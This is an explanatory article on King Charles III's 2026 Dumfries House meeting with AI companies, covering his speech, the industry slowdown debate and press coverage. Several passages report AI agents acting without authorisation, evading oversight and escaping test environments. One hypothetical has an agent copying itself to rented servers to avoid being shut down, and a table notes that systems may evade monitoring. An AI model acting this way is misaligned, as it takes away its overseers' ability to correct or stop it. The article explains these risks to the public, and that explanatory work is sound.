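# King Charles III's warning to AI companies at Dumfries House, September 2026

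## The meeting at Dumfries House and the dispute over slowing AI

On Thursday 17 September 2026, King Charles III opened a meeting on artificial intelligence (AI) at Dumfries House, a country house in Ayrshire, Scotland. Four leading AI companies took part. Nvidia sells most of the world's AI chips, and Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic build AI systems. The King told their representatives that the technology's progress worried him as much as it intrigued him, and asked whether people did not need the means to control it "before it is all too late". News organisations in several countries reported his remarks the same day.

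The King, who by custom keeps out of political arguments, spoke at an unusual moment, whether by choice or by chance. Nine days earlier, a researcher had resigned from Anthropic with a public warning about the whole industry. The heads of several AI companies had since said that their own work should slow down.

### Hosts and format

Charles received the executives at his own charity's headquarters rather than at a government venue. Dumfries House is the base of The King's Foundation, which he founded in 1990. *King Charles to tell AI leaders to keep the technology* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists The King's Foundation as one of the day's four organisers, with the King's Trust, the Sustainable Markets Initiative and the Ditchley Foundation. Charles founded all of them except Ditchley, an independent body that has run off-the-record transatlantic discussions for decades and that supplied the format.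 Buckingham Palace's statement on the day, summarised in *We will not lose control of our destiny* (Stan, 2026), described the King as the convenor of the talks and Ditchley as the facilitator.

The news site Politico reported the planned meeting in early September, before anyone had announced it. It cited two anonymous sources, only one of whom named any guests. The Next Web's *King Charles to host Huang and Hassabis at private AI summit* reported that at that point there was no published agenda, no attendee list and no promise of an account afterwards.

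The Palace released extracts from the King's opening speech in advance and the full text on the day, and let a photographer take pictures for the press. It also said the talks were about whether a shared set of principles could guide the future use of AI. Reporters could quote from a speech that Nvidia's chief executive gave after the King's. The discussion among about 30 executives, policymakers and researchers stayed private.

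### Who came

ABC News' *The king and AI* (2026), a story from the Associated Press (AP) news agency, names four guests:

- Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia
- Demis Hassabis, chair of Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory
- Sarah Friar, chief financial officer of OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT
- Kanishka Narayan, the British government's AI minister, who in July had become the first to hold that post at cabinet level

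Friar is OpenAI's chief financial officer, and Sam Altman is its chief executive. Hassabis co-founded DeepMind and is now its chair, though some reporters still call him its boss.

Anthropic's part in the meeting is less clear. AP, relying on a Palace statement, wrote only that the company's representative "was also expected to attend". *Musk skips King's AI safety summit with world's biggest tech chiefs* (Koopman, 2026) reported on the day of the meeting that Anthropic and Cohere, a Canadian AI company, had sent senior representatives. *King warns of 'existential dangers' posed by artificial intelligence* (O'Sullivan, 2026) also said that someone from Anthropic attended, and Stan's account agrees. Anthropic was therefore represented, which leaves the question of who attended.

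A senior representative of Anthropic attended, but the person's name is unconfirmed. The obvious candidate is Mariano-Florentino (Tino) Cuéllar, who told the London paper City AM that Anthropic was "honoured to take part". Anthropic had hired Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court judge, as its first chief global affairs officer, in charge of its dealings with governments worldwide. Pho (2026), in *Who is Tino Cuéllar, the ex-justice Anthropic trusts to coax the world*, calls him the company's "global face". Attending would have suited his job, but he could have thanked the host on the company's behalf without going, and Koopman does not say he was there.

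O'Sullivan also lists "the Pope's advisor" among those present. This was presumably Paolo Benanti, who advises the Vatican on AI and whom Politico's source had named as a guest. Koopman expected delegates from China as well, which does not confirm that they came. Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds the Grok models, did not attend.

Of the four large companies' chief executives, reporters placed only Huang at Dumfries House, and he opposed a slowdown. The best-known chief executives who supported one were Altman, Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei.

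### Misuse, loss of control and existential danger

Much of the confusion about what the King meant comes from running together three different worries about AI.

Misuse is harm done by people who use an AI system for bad ends. The King called this "falling into the wrong hands". For example, a criminal might ask an AI system to write software to break into a hospital's computers, and the system would do what the criminal wants.

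Loss of control is a situation in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems. It can happen without anyone intending harm. The day before the meeting, OpenAI disclosed six incidents of "unexpected or concerning" behaviour by its own models, a very mild foretaste of such a situation. *The king and AI* (Chan, 2026), an earlier version of the AP story, reports that in one of them a model uploaded a file without asking the user. OpenAI noticed and could report it, so this was not a full loss of control. The fear is that similar incidents could happen on a larger scale, and that people would notice too late or be unable to do anything about them.

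An existential danger is one that threatens humanity's survival or its lasting ability to shape its own future. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, had warned colleagues in an internal message that the unchecked development of superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than any person, created "a risk of causing human extinction" (quoted in Gioino, 2026, *King Charles III holds court with AI's biggest players*).

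Misuse and loss of control are ways AI could cause harm, whereas "existential" describes how bad the harm would be. A terrorist with an AI-designed plague or an AI system that no one can switch off could in principle pose an existential danger, but an uploaded file is neither of these.

The distinction matters for policy because misuse and loss of control need different remedies. A company can limit misuse by restricting who uses its systems and what they can ask for. Those restrictions do little to prevent loss of control, since even the most careful and best-intentioned developer might lose control of its system. Developers do not yet have the methods to prevent this, and finding them takes time, which is why the pace of AI development is in dispute.

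### The slowdown debate

The argument had been going on among specialists for years before it reached a wider public on the evening of 8 September, Pacific time, when Coxon announced the resignation in seven posts on X. Coxon, who was 27, had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, in which it learns from enormous amounts of text. Coxon wrote that neither company was "acting responsibly" and that both were racing towards superintelligence that could improve itself and gambling with people's lives. *I Agree With Jacob*, a blog post published five days later (paddo, 2026), put the thread's views at 169 million. That was 28 times the figure for Jan Leike, a safety researcher whose departure from OpenAI had also attracted attention.

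People resign from AI companies with warnings fairly often, but this case stood out because of the reaction inside Anthropic. Evan Hubinger leads the company's work on alignment science, the study of how to make AI systems act as people intend. Stanciuc (2026) reported the next morning, in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, that Hubinger had replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet. By paddo's account, Anthropic's alignment lead, whose job is to reduce the risk of extinction, also put the chance of it happening this decade at over 10%. That is one expert's judgement, and nobody can check it against a record of past cases.

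Amodei answered on Saturday 12 September with an essay. Paddo quotes him as having already said, "I agree with Jacob much more than I disagree with him". In the essay, Amodei warned that AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, could take over the internet unless companies spent more time on safeguards. He proposed, among other things, that companies and countries work out a coordinated plan for slowing down.

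Reporters differ on how firmly Amodei argued for slowing AI development. Chan reports Amodei as saying that the industry "might need to" slow the pace of its work, while Gioino reports Amodei as saying that it "should deliberately" slow its gains in capability. The most critical account is paddo's, which says that Amodei agreed with the whistleblower and then published a plan to keep building. These accounts differ less than they seem to, because a company that slows down is still building. Someone who thought, as Coxon did, that the companies were behaving irresponsibly could agree with the whole essay and still think it didn't go far enough.

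The proposal depends on companies slowing down together. A company that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals, and if those rivals are less careful, the world may end up no safer. A chief executive can therefore sincerely want the industry to slow down without slowing their own company. This argument is also convenient for chief executives, and their sincerity could be tested only if rival companies agreed to slow down.

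Some AI company leaders supported slowing AI, at least in public. Altman wrote on social media that "AI progress could go very badly" and that slowing it was "well worth the cost". Musk also backed the call. António Guterres, the United Nations secretary-general, had separately warned that AI development needed global coordination.

On 14 September, the Associated Press reported, President Donald Trump called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax", and Gioino records that he dismissed the push for a slowdown. His opposition mattered more than any rival company's refusal because most of the leading developers are American, and the US government was best placed to hold them to a common pace. Competition with Chinese companies was a continuing argument against a slowdown, since on this view one that bound only American laboratories would give China the lead. The most prominent opponent within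 the industry was Huang, who held that each company should be responsible for the safety of its own products.

By the morning of 17 September, whether to slow AI down had become a political dispute in which the president of the United States had taken a side. British monarchs are expected to stay out of such disputes.

### What a king may say

The British monarch does not set policy, take sides on contested questions or lobby. This rule rests more on convention than on any one statute. It exists because ministers decide policy and answer for it to Parliament and the voters, while nobody can vote a king out. The usual formula comes from *The English Constitution* (1867) by the Victorian journalist Walter Bagehot, which gives the sovereign the right to be consulted, to encourage and to warn. Bagehot had in mind private conversations with ministers, but in a public address to foreign technology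 companies the monarch has to keep to statements that hardly anyone would dispute.

Charles had spoken about AI before, in a recorded address to the AI Safety Summit, which the British government held at Bletchley Park in 2023. He said that AI could "completely transform life as we know it", a line The Independent quoted in its headline, and spoke of better medical treatment and of "significant risks" to tackle together. The Next Web observed that almost nobody in the industry would disagree with that.

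Before the Dumfries House meeting, a royal official told Politico that the King would not offer his own views and wanted to "convene, engage, listen and encourage debate". The News International's *King Charles poses as 'neutral convenor' in AI leaders huddle in Scotland* (2026) shows how the press reported this position. The King's speech departed slightly from it, because calling the pace of AI "deeply concerning" expresses a view, even if he introduced it as something "we might readily agree" on. But he named no company or country and endorsed no proposal, including Amodei's.

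It was also fairly safe for the king to voice concern because his ministers had already done so. Two days earlier Louise Haigh, in effect the deputy prime minister, had said that ministers had a "solemn duty" to reduce the risks of AI and must heed the warnings of those developing it. If he had told the companies to slow down, he would have been taking a side against Huang, who was in the room, and against the president of an allied country.

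### What convening can achieve

A monarch's remaining power is to bring people together by invitation, without any authority to decide things for them. Executives who turn down most invitations accept one from a monarch. Charles had already been using this power with the technology industry. Huang and Altman were guests at the Windsor Castle banquet for Trump's state visit in September 2025, and two months later the King presented Huang with an award and a copy of the Bletchley Park address.

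On 28 April 2026, during his state visit to the United States, the King met a group of technology executives in Washington. Huang was there again, with Amazon's founder Jeff Bezos, Apple's Tim Cook, Lisa Su of the chip maker AMD, Marc Benioff of Salesforce and Ruth Porat of Google's parent company, Alphabet. Reuters reported that they discussed funding. The King sympathised with university start-ups that cannot find it, and Huang said that AI and robotics needed investors and a start-up culture. When the King remarked that they were all "deadly competitors", Huang answered that no one had to die. "Really?" said the King, and the executives laughed. Less than five months later, the King spoke seriously to Huang about AI and the taking of life.

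A private meeting that issues no joint statement and takes no votes lets people try out an idea before committing to it, which is most useful when they have nowhere else to discuss it. Hassabis had called in July for a global standards organisation for AI, based in the United States, but there was no obvious forum for the proposal. The American government was asking the G20 group of large economies not to set up mechanisms for governing AI. The European Union already had its AI Act and little interest in adding another layer of rules. Britain's technology agreement with Washington, signed during the 2025 state visit, was on hold over trade disagreements.

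Because the meeting was private, outsiders cannot tell whether the guests spent the day testing ideas or lobbying the ministers beside them. AP described the King as an influential figurehead in a debate that mainly involves American companies and their Chinese rivals, with Britain in a smaller but still vital role. His invitation could not compel anyone to act afterwards, and the executives left Ayrshire without publicly committing to any change. Contact did continue, and on 4 December McElroy (2026) reported in *King Charles leads push against 'misuse' of AI technology* on a further royal effort, this time with Hassabis and the prime minister, Andy Burnham, alongside the King.

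## What the King said in the opening speech

The King stayed for only 20 minutes, according to a CNN report reproduced in Your Democracy's *the king of england vs the next ruling intelligence* (2026), and then left the guests to what he hoped would be "productive" discussions. The speech is therefore almost everything the public heard from him that day.

Buckingham Palace published the full text as "The King's speech at the AI Summit in Scotland", but the wording and order here come from news reports that quoted the speech, chiefly by AP and Reuters. O'Sullivan quoted the longest unbroken passage, which has five sentences and about 115 words and ends with the question about control. The order of the other passages is less certain. The King probably thanked the guests near the start, as speakers usually do, and spoke the sentence about their task near the end.

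The Palace's website also has a one-line summary of the speech, in the list of recent speeches beneath older pages such as *His Majesty The King's reply to the message of condolence* (2022). According to the summary, decisions made "at this formative time" will shape the world future generations inherit. Many of the neighbouring entries quote the speeches they link to, so this is probably the King's own sentence.

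The King's audience included Tino Cuéllar, who represented Anthropic, and Paolo Benanti, the papal adviser, according to the Reuters report *King Charles warns AI leaders of 'existential dangers'* (2026) in The Express Tribune.

### From medicine to the wrong hands

The King began the passage that O'Sullivan printed by suggesting that everyone "might readily agree" that AI's substance and pace were "both intriguing and deeply concerning in equal measure". Substance presumably means what AI systems can do, and pace means how quickly their abilities are growing. Slowing development would give more time to people worried about the pace, but people worried about the substance may want certain systems never to exist.

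The King came closest to the debate over slowing AI when he said its pace was concerning, but he did not call for a slowdown. On the Monday of that week, Sam Altman had written that progress "should be slower than it otherwise could be".

He then spoke of AI's "immense capacity to improve and save life", giving the life sciences and medicine as his example. He had been more specific in his recorded address to the 2023 Bletchley Park summit. Fox News' *King Charles III addresses Bletchley Park AI summit* quotes him on cancer, heart disease and Alzheimer's, and on AI's potential to speed up the journey to net-zero emissions.

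After describing AI's promise, the King said that those who created these technologies were "now increasingly warning" that AI might develop "darker capacities", perhaps including the capacity to take life. He used the word "life" in describing both the promise and the danger. In medicine, the two are hard to separate, because a system that can predict how a molecule will act in the body could help a chemist design a drug or help someone else design a poison. Restricting access to the system would make the poison less likely but might also delay the drug. The King did not discuss this trade-off.

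The King then said that there seemed "urgency in adequately considering" the "existential dangers" of AI "falling into the wrong hands" and of its use in catastrophic ways. This sentence supplied most of the day's headlines. The News International's *Palace releases King Charles message as monarch warns AI leaders* (2026) also includes the phrase he used to soften it, "if I may say so". The urgency he described was in considering the dangers, and he set no deadline for acting on them.

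The King was this cautious throughout the passage, using "might", "perhaps", "if I may say so", "seems" and "potentially" in five sentences. Some of that caution is ordinary royal courtesy, but it also kept him from claiming to know something about AI that the experts in front of him disputed.

When the King reported the creators' warning, he spoke of AI itself developing dangerous abilities, but in the next sentence he spoke of people getting hold of AI and using it. The two ideas are compatible, since an AI system has to be capable of something terrible before anyone can use it for that purpose. But the King drew a concern about misuse from that month's warnings by Jacob Coxon and Dario Amodei, which were largely about loss of control, not about terrorists or criminals.

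### The exact wording of the control question

O'Sullivan's text gives the King's question as "Surely, we need sufficient means of control before it is all too late?" CNN has the same words, and Reuters differs only by a comma. Chan's AP report adds one word, beginning the question "Surely, then, we need".

The Palace had released extracts before the King spoke, so he may have added or dropped the word "then" as he read, or a reporter may have made a slip. The difference slightly affects the argument. In both versions, the question directly follows the sentence about AI falling into the wrong hands. With "then", the need for means of control is a conclusion drawn from that risk. Without it, the connection is looser, and a listener could take the question as a comment on everything the King had said about AI so far.

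A British speaker who begins a question with "surely" is usually making a claim and inviting the listener to agree. No guest was likely to dispute that control should be sufficient. The form suited a king because it let him state a view without demanding anything.

In the speech, "we" might mean humanity, governments or the companies in the room. The King did not say whether the control would apply to AI systems or to the people who use them, or how anyone would know whether it was sufficient.

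A recent British case shows why sufficiency is the difficult part. The government's AI Security Institute tests advanced AI models for dangers. According to the CNN report on Your Democracy, the Financial Times had reported earlier that month that Anthropic, for the first time, did not submit its latest model to the institute. Outside testing is a means of control in a weak sense, since it tells a government what a system can do, but it is hard to call such testing sufficient if a company can decline to take part.

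### What he asked the guests to consider

The King asked his guests to consider what fundamental principles should guide the development of AI, how people could harness its benefits "with safety at its heart", and how to "build international cooperation and consensus" to that end.

The King used his firmest language in the published quotations when he spoke about principles. He thanked the guests for considering the principles that "should – and must – guide" AI's development in the years ahead. "Must" is a strong word for a constitutional monarch, but he did not say what any of the principles were. Nobody had yet agreed on them, and he was asking the companies themselves to help work them out.

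The News International reported that the Palace later shared a group photograph of the King and his guests, with his thanks for the guests' "thoughtful stewardship" and his remarks on principles. The Palace did not include his remarks on existential dangers, which newspapers reported.

The King asked how to obtain AI's benefits safely, which assumes that companies will go on developing it. Coxon's resignation had raised the more basic question of whether companies should be building superintelligent AI on anything like the current schedule, but no report of the speech mentions the King asking it.

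The King had called for international cooperation before. At Bletchley Park, he urged the world's leading nations to face AI's risks with "urgency, unity and collective strength". In 2024, according to CNN, he told Commonwealth leaders that AI should be something that "works for our societies, not against them". When he gave Nvidia's Jensen Huang a copy of the Bletchley Park address, he began with "there's something I want to talk to you about", as Huang recalled in the BBC's *King handed Nvidia boss a letter warning of AI dangers*.

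The audience had changed since 2023, when the King addressed governments, which can pass laws and sign treaties. In 2026 he spoke mainly to companies, which can agree to share information about dangerous incidents or to test their models in the same way, but cannot bind a country. The only minister reporters named at the meeting was Britain's Kanishka Narayan.

The request for consensus is also hard to reconcile with the King's talk of urgency. Consensus takes time, and anyone who refuses to join can block it. Any agreement that included both President Trump and Huang would have to leave out the slowdown that Amodei wanted. Like Amodei, the King wanted countries to work together, but he asked for cooperation on safety and did not mention speed.

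### Humanity, community and the natural world

The King told the executives that their task was "not merely to advance technology" but also to make sure that it stayed "firmly in the service of humanity, community and the natural world".

In the control question, the King says that "we" need means of control, but in this sentence the task lies before "you", the people in the room. Read together, the two sentences suggest that everyone has a stake in controlling AI and that developers have the job of making it serve people. This is close to Huang's view of where responsibility lies, though Huang also rejected a common slowdown and the King did not.

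The King probably meant local communities when he spoke of "community". O'Sullivan reports that the conference aimed to find uses of AI that "strengthen local communities", as well as uses that benefit society and improve people's lives.

Speeches about AI safety usually concern harm to people and mention the natural world less often. The subject is typical of Charles, who has campaigned on the environment for most of his adult life and tends to treat technology, society and nature as parts of one system. He explained the connection in December, when he brought up the idea of harmony. The New Indian Express' *King Charles III and tech leaders unveil principles* (2026) quotes him as saying that innovation belongs "within the wider systems upon which we all depend". He had presented AI in 2023 as something that might help the environment, and by 2026 he was telling AI companies that they had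 a duty towards it.

He did not explain what the companies should do when these duties conflict. For example, a data centre that runs medical research may serve humanity well while using much of the electricity and water available to the people living nearby.

The King also gave the speech a religious tone, saying that "our humanity must remain sacred". He spoke of people who wanted reassurance that humanity would not lose control of its destiny.

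### Misuse as the danger, control as the remedy

Even if every guest had agreed that the world needed sufficient means of control, the right next step would have depended on which danger they had in mind.

To keep AI out of the wrong hands, a company can check who its customers are, train its models to refuse dangerous requests and keep its most capable systems off the open market. It also needs good security. A trained model is a large file of numbers called weights, and a thief who copies the file can run the system without any of the company's restrictions. Governments can add laws that punish people who use AI to do harm, or that make companies liable when they are careless. All of these measures work on people, because they either stop them from getting hold of a system or deter them from using it.

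Loss of control can happen without such a person. CNN reported that OpenAI, Meta and Anthropic had all disclosed cases in which AI agents escaped from a test environment and hacked into another organisation. Chan adds that the incidents OpenAI disclosed on the eve of the meeting included models acting without authorisation, coordinating with other models and evading oversight. As far as these accounts show, nobody had stolen the models and no criminal was instructing them, so the King would presumably have said they were in the right hands.

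In such cases, developers need to be able to correct or stop the system. Correcting it requires them to notice the fault and retrain the system, which is much harder if the system hides it. If the system has spread to computers they cannot reach, they cannot stop it, because they would have to switch off every copy.

Some measures help with both dangers, though seldom equally:

| Means of control | Against misuse | Against loss of control |
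|---|---|---|
| Checking customers and refusing dangerous requests | Strong, while the company runs the system itself | Weak |
| Protecting the weights | Strong against theft | Some help, if the same barriers stop a system from copying itself elsewhere |
| Criminal law and liability | Deters people and punishes them afterwards | Indirect, by making developers more careful |
| Monitoring what a system does | Can reveal a malicious user | Essential, but a system may learn to evade it |
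| Retraining a faulty system | Can teach it to refuse more requests | Strong, if developers find the fault in time |
| Switching a system off | Works only on copies the company controls | Strong, if no copies have escaped |

The two aims can also conflict, so "more control" of one kind can mean less of another. An AI system that always obeyed its user would be easy to control in one sense, but it would also be very useful to a terrorist. A system that refuses harmful orders is harder to misuse, but developers then have to make sure it does not also refuse when they try to correct it or shut it down.

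In the published quotations, the King does not separate these meanings. He names misuse as the danger and asks for "means of control", a phrase broad enough to cover every row of the table, so news organisations could fairly interpret it differently. Reuters wrote of safeguards against AI in the wrong hands, while in Gioino's headline the King warned that it might soon be too late to rein in the technology itself. The Reuters version stays closer to the order of his sentences. Gioino's better fits the week's news, and it also fits the King's later sentence about serving humanity, because a system that nobody can correct or stop does not reliably serve anyone.

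The King's phrase "wrong hands" implies that there are right hands, and the executives listening had good reason to think of their own. Had he spoken instead of developers losing control of their systems, he would have been describing a danger that those executives' companies might create through their ordinary work. It would be unfair, though, to expect a layman to classify the risks precisely in a short speech. The guests knew the difference between a stolen model and one that doesn't follow instructions, and the broad phrase allowed them to discuss both in private.

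Pope Leo XIV had been less comforting in May, when he wrote in an encyclical, a formal letter of church teaching, that AI must not remain in the hands "of a few". By that standard, the largest AI companies might be the wrong ones to control AI, however responsibly they behaved. The King did not raise this point in his speech, though Benanti could have raised it with the companies over lunch.

### No law, pause or deadline

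The King named no country or company, as Chan observed. His most specific reference was to "those who have created these technologies", although the loudest warnings had come from Anthropic's staff.

The King also does not appear to have proposed a law, a pause, a licensing scheme or a new regulator. Reporters had the complete text and were already covering a dispute about these measures, so if he had endorsed any of them, they would have made it their main story.

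The King did not give a date for "before it is all too late" or say what would count as too late. For theft, it might be the day someone copies a dangerous model. For loss of control, it might be the day a system can no longer be switched off, which people might not recognise at the time. A government that wanted to act on the King's warning would first have to decide what counts as too late, because a rule that took effect after that point would be no use.

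The limits on what a monarch may say explain most of these omissions. The King asked the guests for principles and left the solutions to them, and Reuters did not expect the meeting to produce a binding agreement. Benanti has urged governments to slow AI development and Huang thinks a slowdown is a mistake, but both could have agreed with every sentence that reporters quoted from the speech.

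## The sentence about not losing control of our destiny

When shared, Stan's story on The Next Web on 17 September appeared as a link titled "We will not lose control of our destiny", with the King named as the speaker. He did say those words in that order, but as part of a longer sentence in which he made no promise.

### The full sentence

Stan opens the story with the whole sentence, which breaks down like this:

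- The King was speaking about "those in our world who value deeply our humanity and its vital moral component".
- He told the AI leaders that these people were "anxiously seeking your reassurance".
- They wanted to hear "that we will not lose control of our destiny, or our souls".

The sentence almost certainly comes from the King's opening speech, though Stan writes only that the King "told AI leaders" this. Stan goes straight on to the Palace's published text of the speech, and the discussion afterwards was private, so a reporter would have had few other ways to get such a long remark word for word. The King was also addressing the whole room ("your reassurance"), in prose that sounds written in advance.

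Neither Chan, in the AP report, nor O'Sullivan used the sentence. That is only weak evidence against it, because reporters with a full text choose which lines to quote, and both chose the shorter question about "sufficient means of control". The Palace does not seem to have promoted the sentence either. On the morning of the meeting, *King Charles to tell AI leaders* (Stanciuc, 2026) led with the appeal to keep AI in the service of humanity. The News International reported that the Palace later posted the King's thanks to his guests with the group photograph.

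### How the shortened version changes the meaning

On their own, the eight words sound like a vow. A national leader might say them in wartime to express confidence, or at least determination. With enough stress on "will", they could also be a demand, meaning the public refuses to let AI companies take away its future.

In the full sentence, the words come after "reassurance that", so they express what people wanted to be told. When a patient asks a surgeon for reassurance that an operation will work, nobody has yet said that it will, and the patient probably has some doubt. Similarly, the people the King described feared that humanity might lose control and wanted AI developers to tell them it would not. The closest plain version is the question "Can you assure us that we will not lose control of our destiny?"

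The full sentence therefore supports reading the words as a request and rules out a promise by the King. Whether the request amounted to a demand is harder to say. Bloomberg's headline writers may have thought so, since in the web address of its story, which Stan links to, the King wants AI chiefs "to promise" to protect mankind. The King made clear who had to answer, but in this sentence he didn't say or imply what would happen if they refused, as people who make demands usually do.

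He also made the request on behalf of other people. The Next Web reported that an official had said beforehand that the King would not offer his own views, and by passing on other people's worries he could say he had kept to that. That claim would be weak, though, because he described the worried people as those who care deeply about "our humanity", and it is hard to believe he didn't count himself among them. He didn't say who else he meant. They could have been religious leaders, campaigners, or members of the public who had written to him.

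Gioino's headline makes a milder edit of the same kind. It quotes the King as saying "We need sufficient means of control before it is all too late", without "surely" or the question mark, although the original question appears further down. This changes the meaning little, since the original was barely a question. Cutting "reassurance" changes it more, because the King then appears sure of something that the people he was describing doubted.

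Reassurance can also leave people no safer. A surgeon can reassure a patient by showing good results from earlier operations or by sounding calm, but only the results are evidence of the risk. The executives could easily have sounded calm, but an honest guarantee would have been much harder, given that Evan Hubinger of Anthropic had said the week before that the company had no plan yet.

### Control of machines and control of destiny

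Three years earlier, according to LBC's *There is a risk humans could lose control of AI machines* (2023), Oliver Dowden, then deputy prime minister, told the United Nations General Assembly that Britain's coming AI summit would address the risk of "losing control of the machines".

The King spoke of losing control of our destiny, which could happen even if every machine did exactly what its owner told it to do. People can also lose control of a machine for an hour and regain it without any harm to their future.

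On the most sensible reading, losing control of our destiny would mean permanently losing the ability to notice that things are going badly and change course. People have had some of that ability, through elections, laws, treaties and sometimes revolts, even though humanity has never chosen its destiny and nobody chose the Black Death or the First World War. The loss could happen suddenly, if people failed to stop a dangerous AI system, or gradually, if they handed over one decision after another to AI.

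### A sudden loss of control

Suppose a company has an AI agent keep its online service running and scores the agent by hours without an outage. The agent works out that a common cause of outages is the company's engineers, who sometimes switch the service off for maintenance. It uses the company's payment details to rent servers from another provider and puts a copy of itself there as a backup.

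At two in the morning an engineer notices the bill and cancels the agent's passwords. The original stops working. The copy detects this, treats it as an outage, and makes three more copies with other providers. On Friday afternoon one engineer could have stopped the agent with one command, but by Saturday the company has to find every copy and persuade other firms to shut them down. It can't be certain it has found the last one. Nobody meant any harm, and the agent was doing what its score rewarded.

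This would be a serious short-term problem for one company. To threaten humanity's future, the agent would also have to be much better than people at planning and hiding, and have access to weapons or to systems that people cannot live without. A sceptic can add that the largest AI models run on expensive specialised chips, so a runaway copy has far fewer places to hide than an ordinary computer virus. That is a good objection for now, but it gets weaker as more data centres open and smaller models become more capable.

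A former British defence secretary considers the danger serious enough to outlaw the most powerful systems. In *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, a guest commentary for the London defence think tank RUSI, the former minister recalls believing for much of a career in government that nuclear war was the most dangerous threat facing humanity. The comparison fits a sudden loss of control, because in both cases the decisive events could be over before a parliament had time to meet. It also explains why someone might prefer a ban to better off switches, since a system might be able to prevent people from switching it off, and the safest time to stop such a system is before anyone builds it.

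### A gradual loss of control

Suppose a government department uses AI to recommend decisions on 10,000 welfare claims a day. An official needs six minutes to check each one, so checking them all takes 1,000 hours, or 125 people working eight hours each. The department employs those people at first, and they find few mistakes. After two years, a minister who needs to save money tells the department to check only one claim in twenty, which takes seven people.

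By the fifth year the AI system holds more information about how the rules work in practice than anyone in the department, so officials ask it to draft new ones. Later they let it prepare the budget too, and it negotiates the totals with other ministries' systems faster than any official can follow. Most of the people who used to decide claims themselves have retired.

In the tenth year, a new minister takes office after an election, having promised more generous payments. The minister drops the plan because the system forecasts that it will exhaust the fund. The forecast may well be right, but nobody left in the department can tell, and the other AI systems the minister consults learned from much the same data.

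The system has always followed its instructions. Its off switch works, but a minister who used it would leave millions of people without their payments that week. Citizens still vote and ministers still sign the papers, but elections no longer change much. Nobody could name the day the department lost control, and every step towards that point saved money or improved the service.

People have always handed decisions to others, including civil servants, doctors and judges, and have mostly been better off for it. Delegation does little harm as long as people can take a decision back without more expense or disruption than they can bear. The department could have kept that ability by paying a group of officials to go on deciding some claims without the system. In most years those officials would have had little to show for their salaries, which would have made them an obvious target for cuts.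 Businesses face the same pressure, because a firm that insists on human checks may be slower than a rival that doesn't.

A gradual loss of control can also make a sudden one more dangerous. A system that already pays out welfare and drafts budgets can do far more damage if it escapes than an agent that only runs a company's website, because people gave it more power while it was behaving well.

### Which kind of loss the King meant

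The King's sentence is ambiguous on this point, but elsewhere in the speech he speaks of "catastrophic" uses and of acting "before it is all too late", which suggests a sudden event. His request for "your reassurance" also suggests one, because an AI company can address that danger by testing its systems, limiting what they have access to and demonstrating that it can shut them down. A company cannot promise that governments and voters will go on making their own decisions, because that is largely up to them.

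The last three words, "or our souls", suggest the opposite. The King may have meant losing control of our souls, or simply losing them. The second meaning seems more likely from a king who is also Supreme Governor of the Church of England. It is the older idiom, familiar from the King James Bible's verse about a man who gains the whole world and loses his own soul. The man in that verse loses his soul in a bargain, giving up something worth more than what he wanted and got.

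That is much closer to the welfare department than to the runaway agent. Deciding whether a stranger deserves help is a moral task as well as an administrative one, and people who stop doing it may get worse at it. The King's phrase about humanity's "vital moral component" fits this worry, and a reliable off switch would not remove it. He may have had both kinds of loss in mind, or he may not have distinguished between them.

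### The Bletchley Park message of 2023

The King had raised a related subject in his video message to the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park, which representatives of nearly 30 countries attended. *King warns of urgent need to ‘combat significant risks of powerful AI’* (Elston, 2023) reports him saying that many of the age's greatest thinkers considered the rise of AI as important as the discovery of electricity, the splitting of the atom or even the harnessing of fire.

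He then said that AI was advancing "towards models that some predict could surpass human abilities, even human understanding". A model could surpass human understanding by grasping things that people can't, or by working in ways that people can't follow. Either would make the model harder to control, because people can't properly check a decision without understanding the reasons for it. The minister has this problem in the tenth year of the welfare example.

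The King did not draw that conclusion in 2023. In the passages that Elston quotes, he asked for the technology to remain "safe and secure" and never used the word "control". He named dangers to privacy, livelihoods and democracy, along with "unintended consequences" in general. These are serious, but governments had been dealing with versions of them long before AI. He thanked the delegates for laying the foundation of a consensus that would make AI "a force for good in this world".

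His ministers were already speaking more bluntly. Dowden had made the remark about losing control of the machines in September 2023, weeks before the summit. On 26 October, in *Prime Minister's speech on AI*, Sunak (2023) told an audience at the Royal Society that the "easy speech" would have been about AI's opportunities, and spoke of a global responsibility to address its risks. So the idea of losing control was familiar in British politics well before the King took it up.

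The King's own mention of control was new in 2026, as was his reference to the soul. In 2023 he attributed the prediction about human understanding to "some", but at Dumfries House he cited the warnings of those who had created the technology and passed on the public's anxiety to the companies building it.

There was also more evidence by then, including the six incidents OpenAI had disclosed the day before the meeting. None of them put humanity's destiny in doubt, but the companies now had actual failures to study and explain, and people seeking reassurance could ask about them.

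## The reported concern that AI could take human life

The claim that the King feared AI might become capable of taking human life comes from one sentence of his opening speech, in which he passed on a warning from the people who build the technology. Two news sites directly quoted his words about AI taking life.

### Where the line appeared

O'Sullivan published the sentence on the Scottish technology site FutureScot at 4:52 pm British time on the day of the meeting. In it, the King says the creators of AI are "now increasingly warning" that it "risks developing darker capacities – perhaps even to take life". Stan published the same words in shorter quotations on The Next Web 40 minutes later.

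O'Sullivan may not have been the first to quote the line, since any reporter with the Palace's text could have used it. At least one early story omitted it. More than three hours before O'Sullivan, Conti (2026), in *Intelligenza artificiale, l’allarme di Re Carlo III*, quoted the King in Italian on AI's substance and speed, and on keeping control of humanity's future destiny. Conti may have had only the Palace's advance extracts, which perhaps left the line out. O'Sullivan's quotation starts at "Ladies and Gentlemen", which suggests O'Sullivan had the full text.

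The version closest to "capable of taking human life" is in Spanish. RT's *Profundamente preocupante* (2026), which the Russian state broadcaster published early the next morning, reports AI's creators as warning that it could develop darker aspects, "hasta el punto de ser capaces de acabar con vidas" (to the point of being capable of ending lives). This is a paraphrase, printed without quotation marks. RT's state ownership may influence what it chooses to report about the King, but this sentence is easy to check because the story links to the Palace's text. The Spanish follows O'Sullivan's English almost clause by clause.

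| Report | Time of publication (British time) | What it has on taking life |
|---|---|---|
| Conti | 17 September, 1:26 pm | Nothing |
| O'Sullivan | 17 September, 4:52 pm | Direct quotation of the whole sentence |
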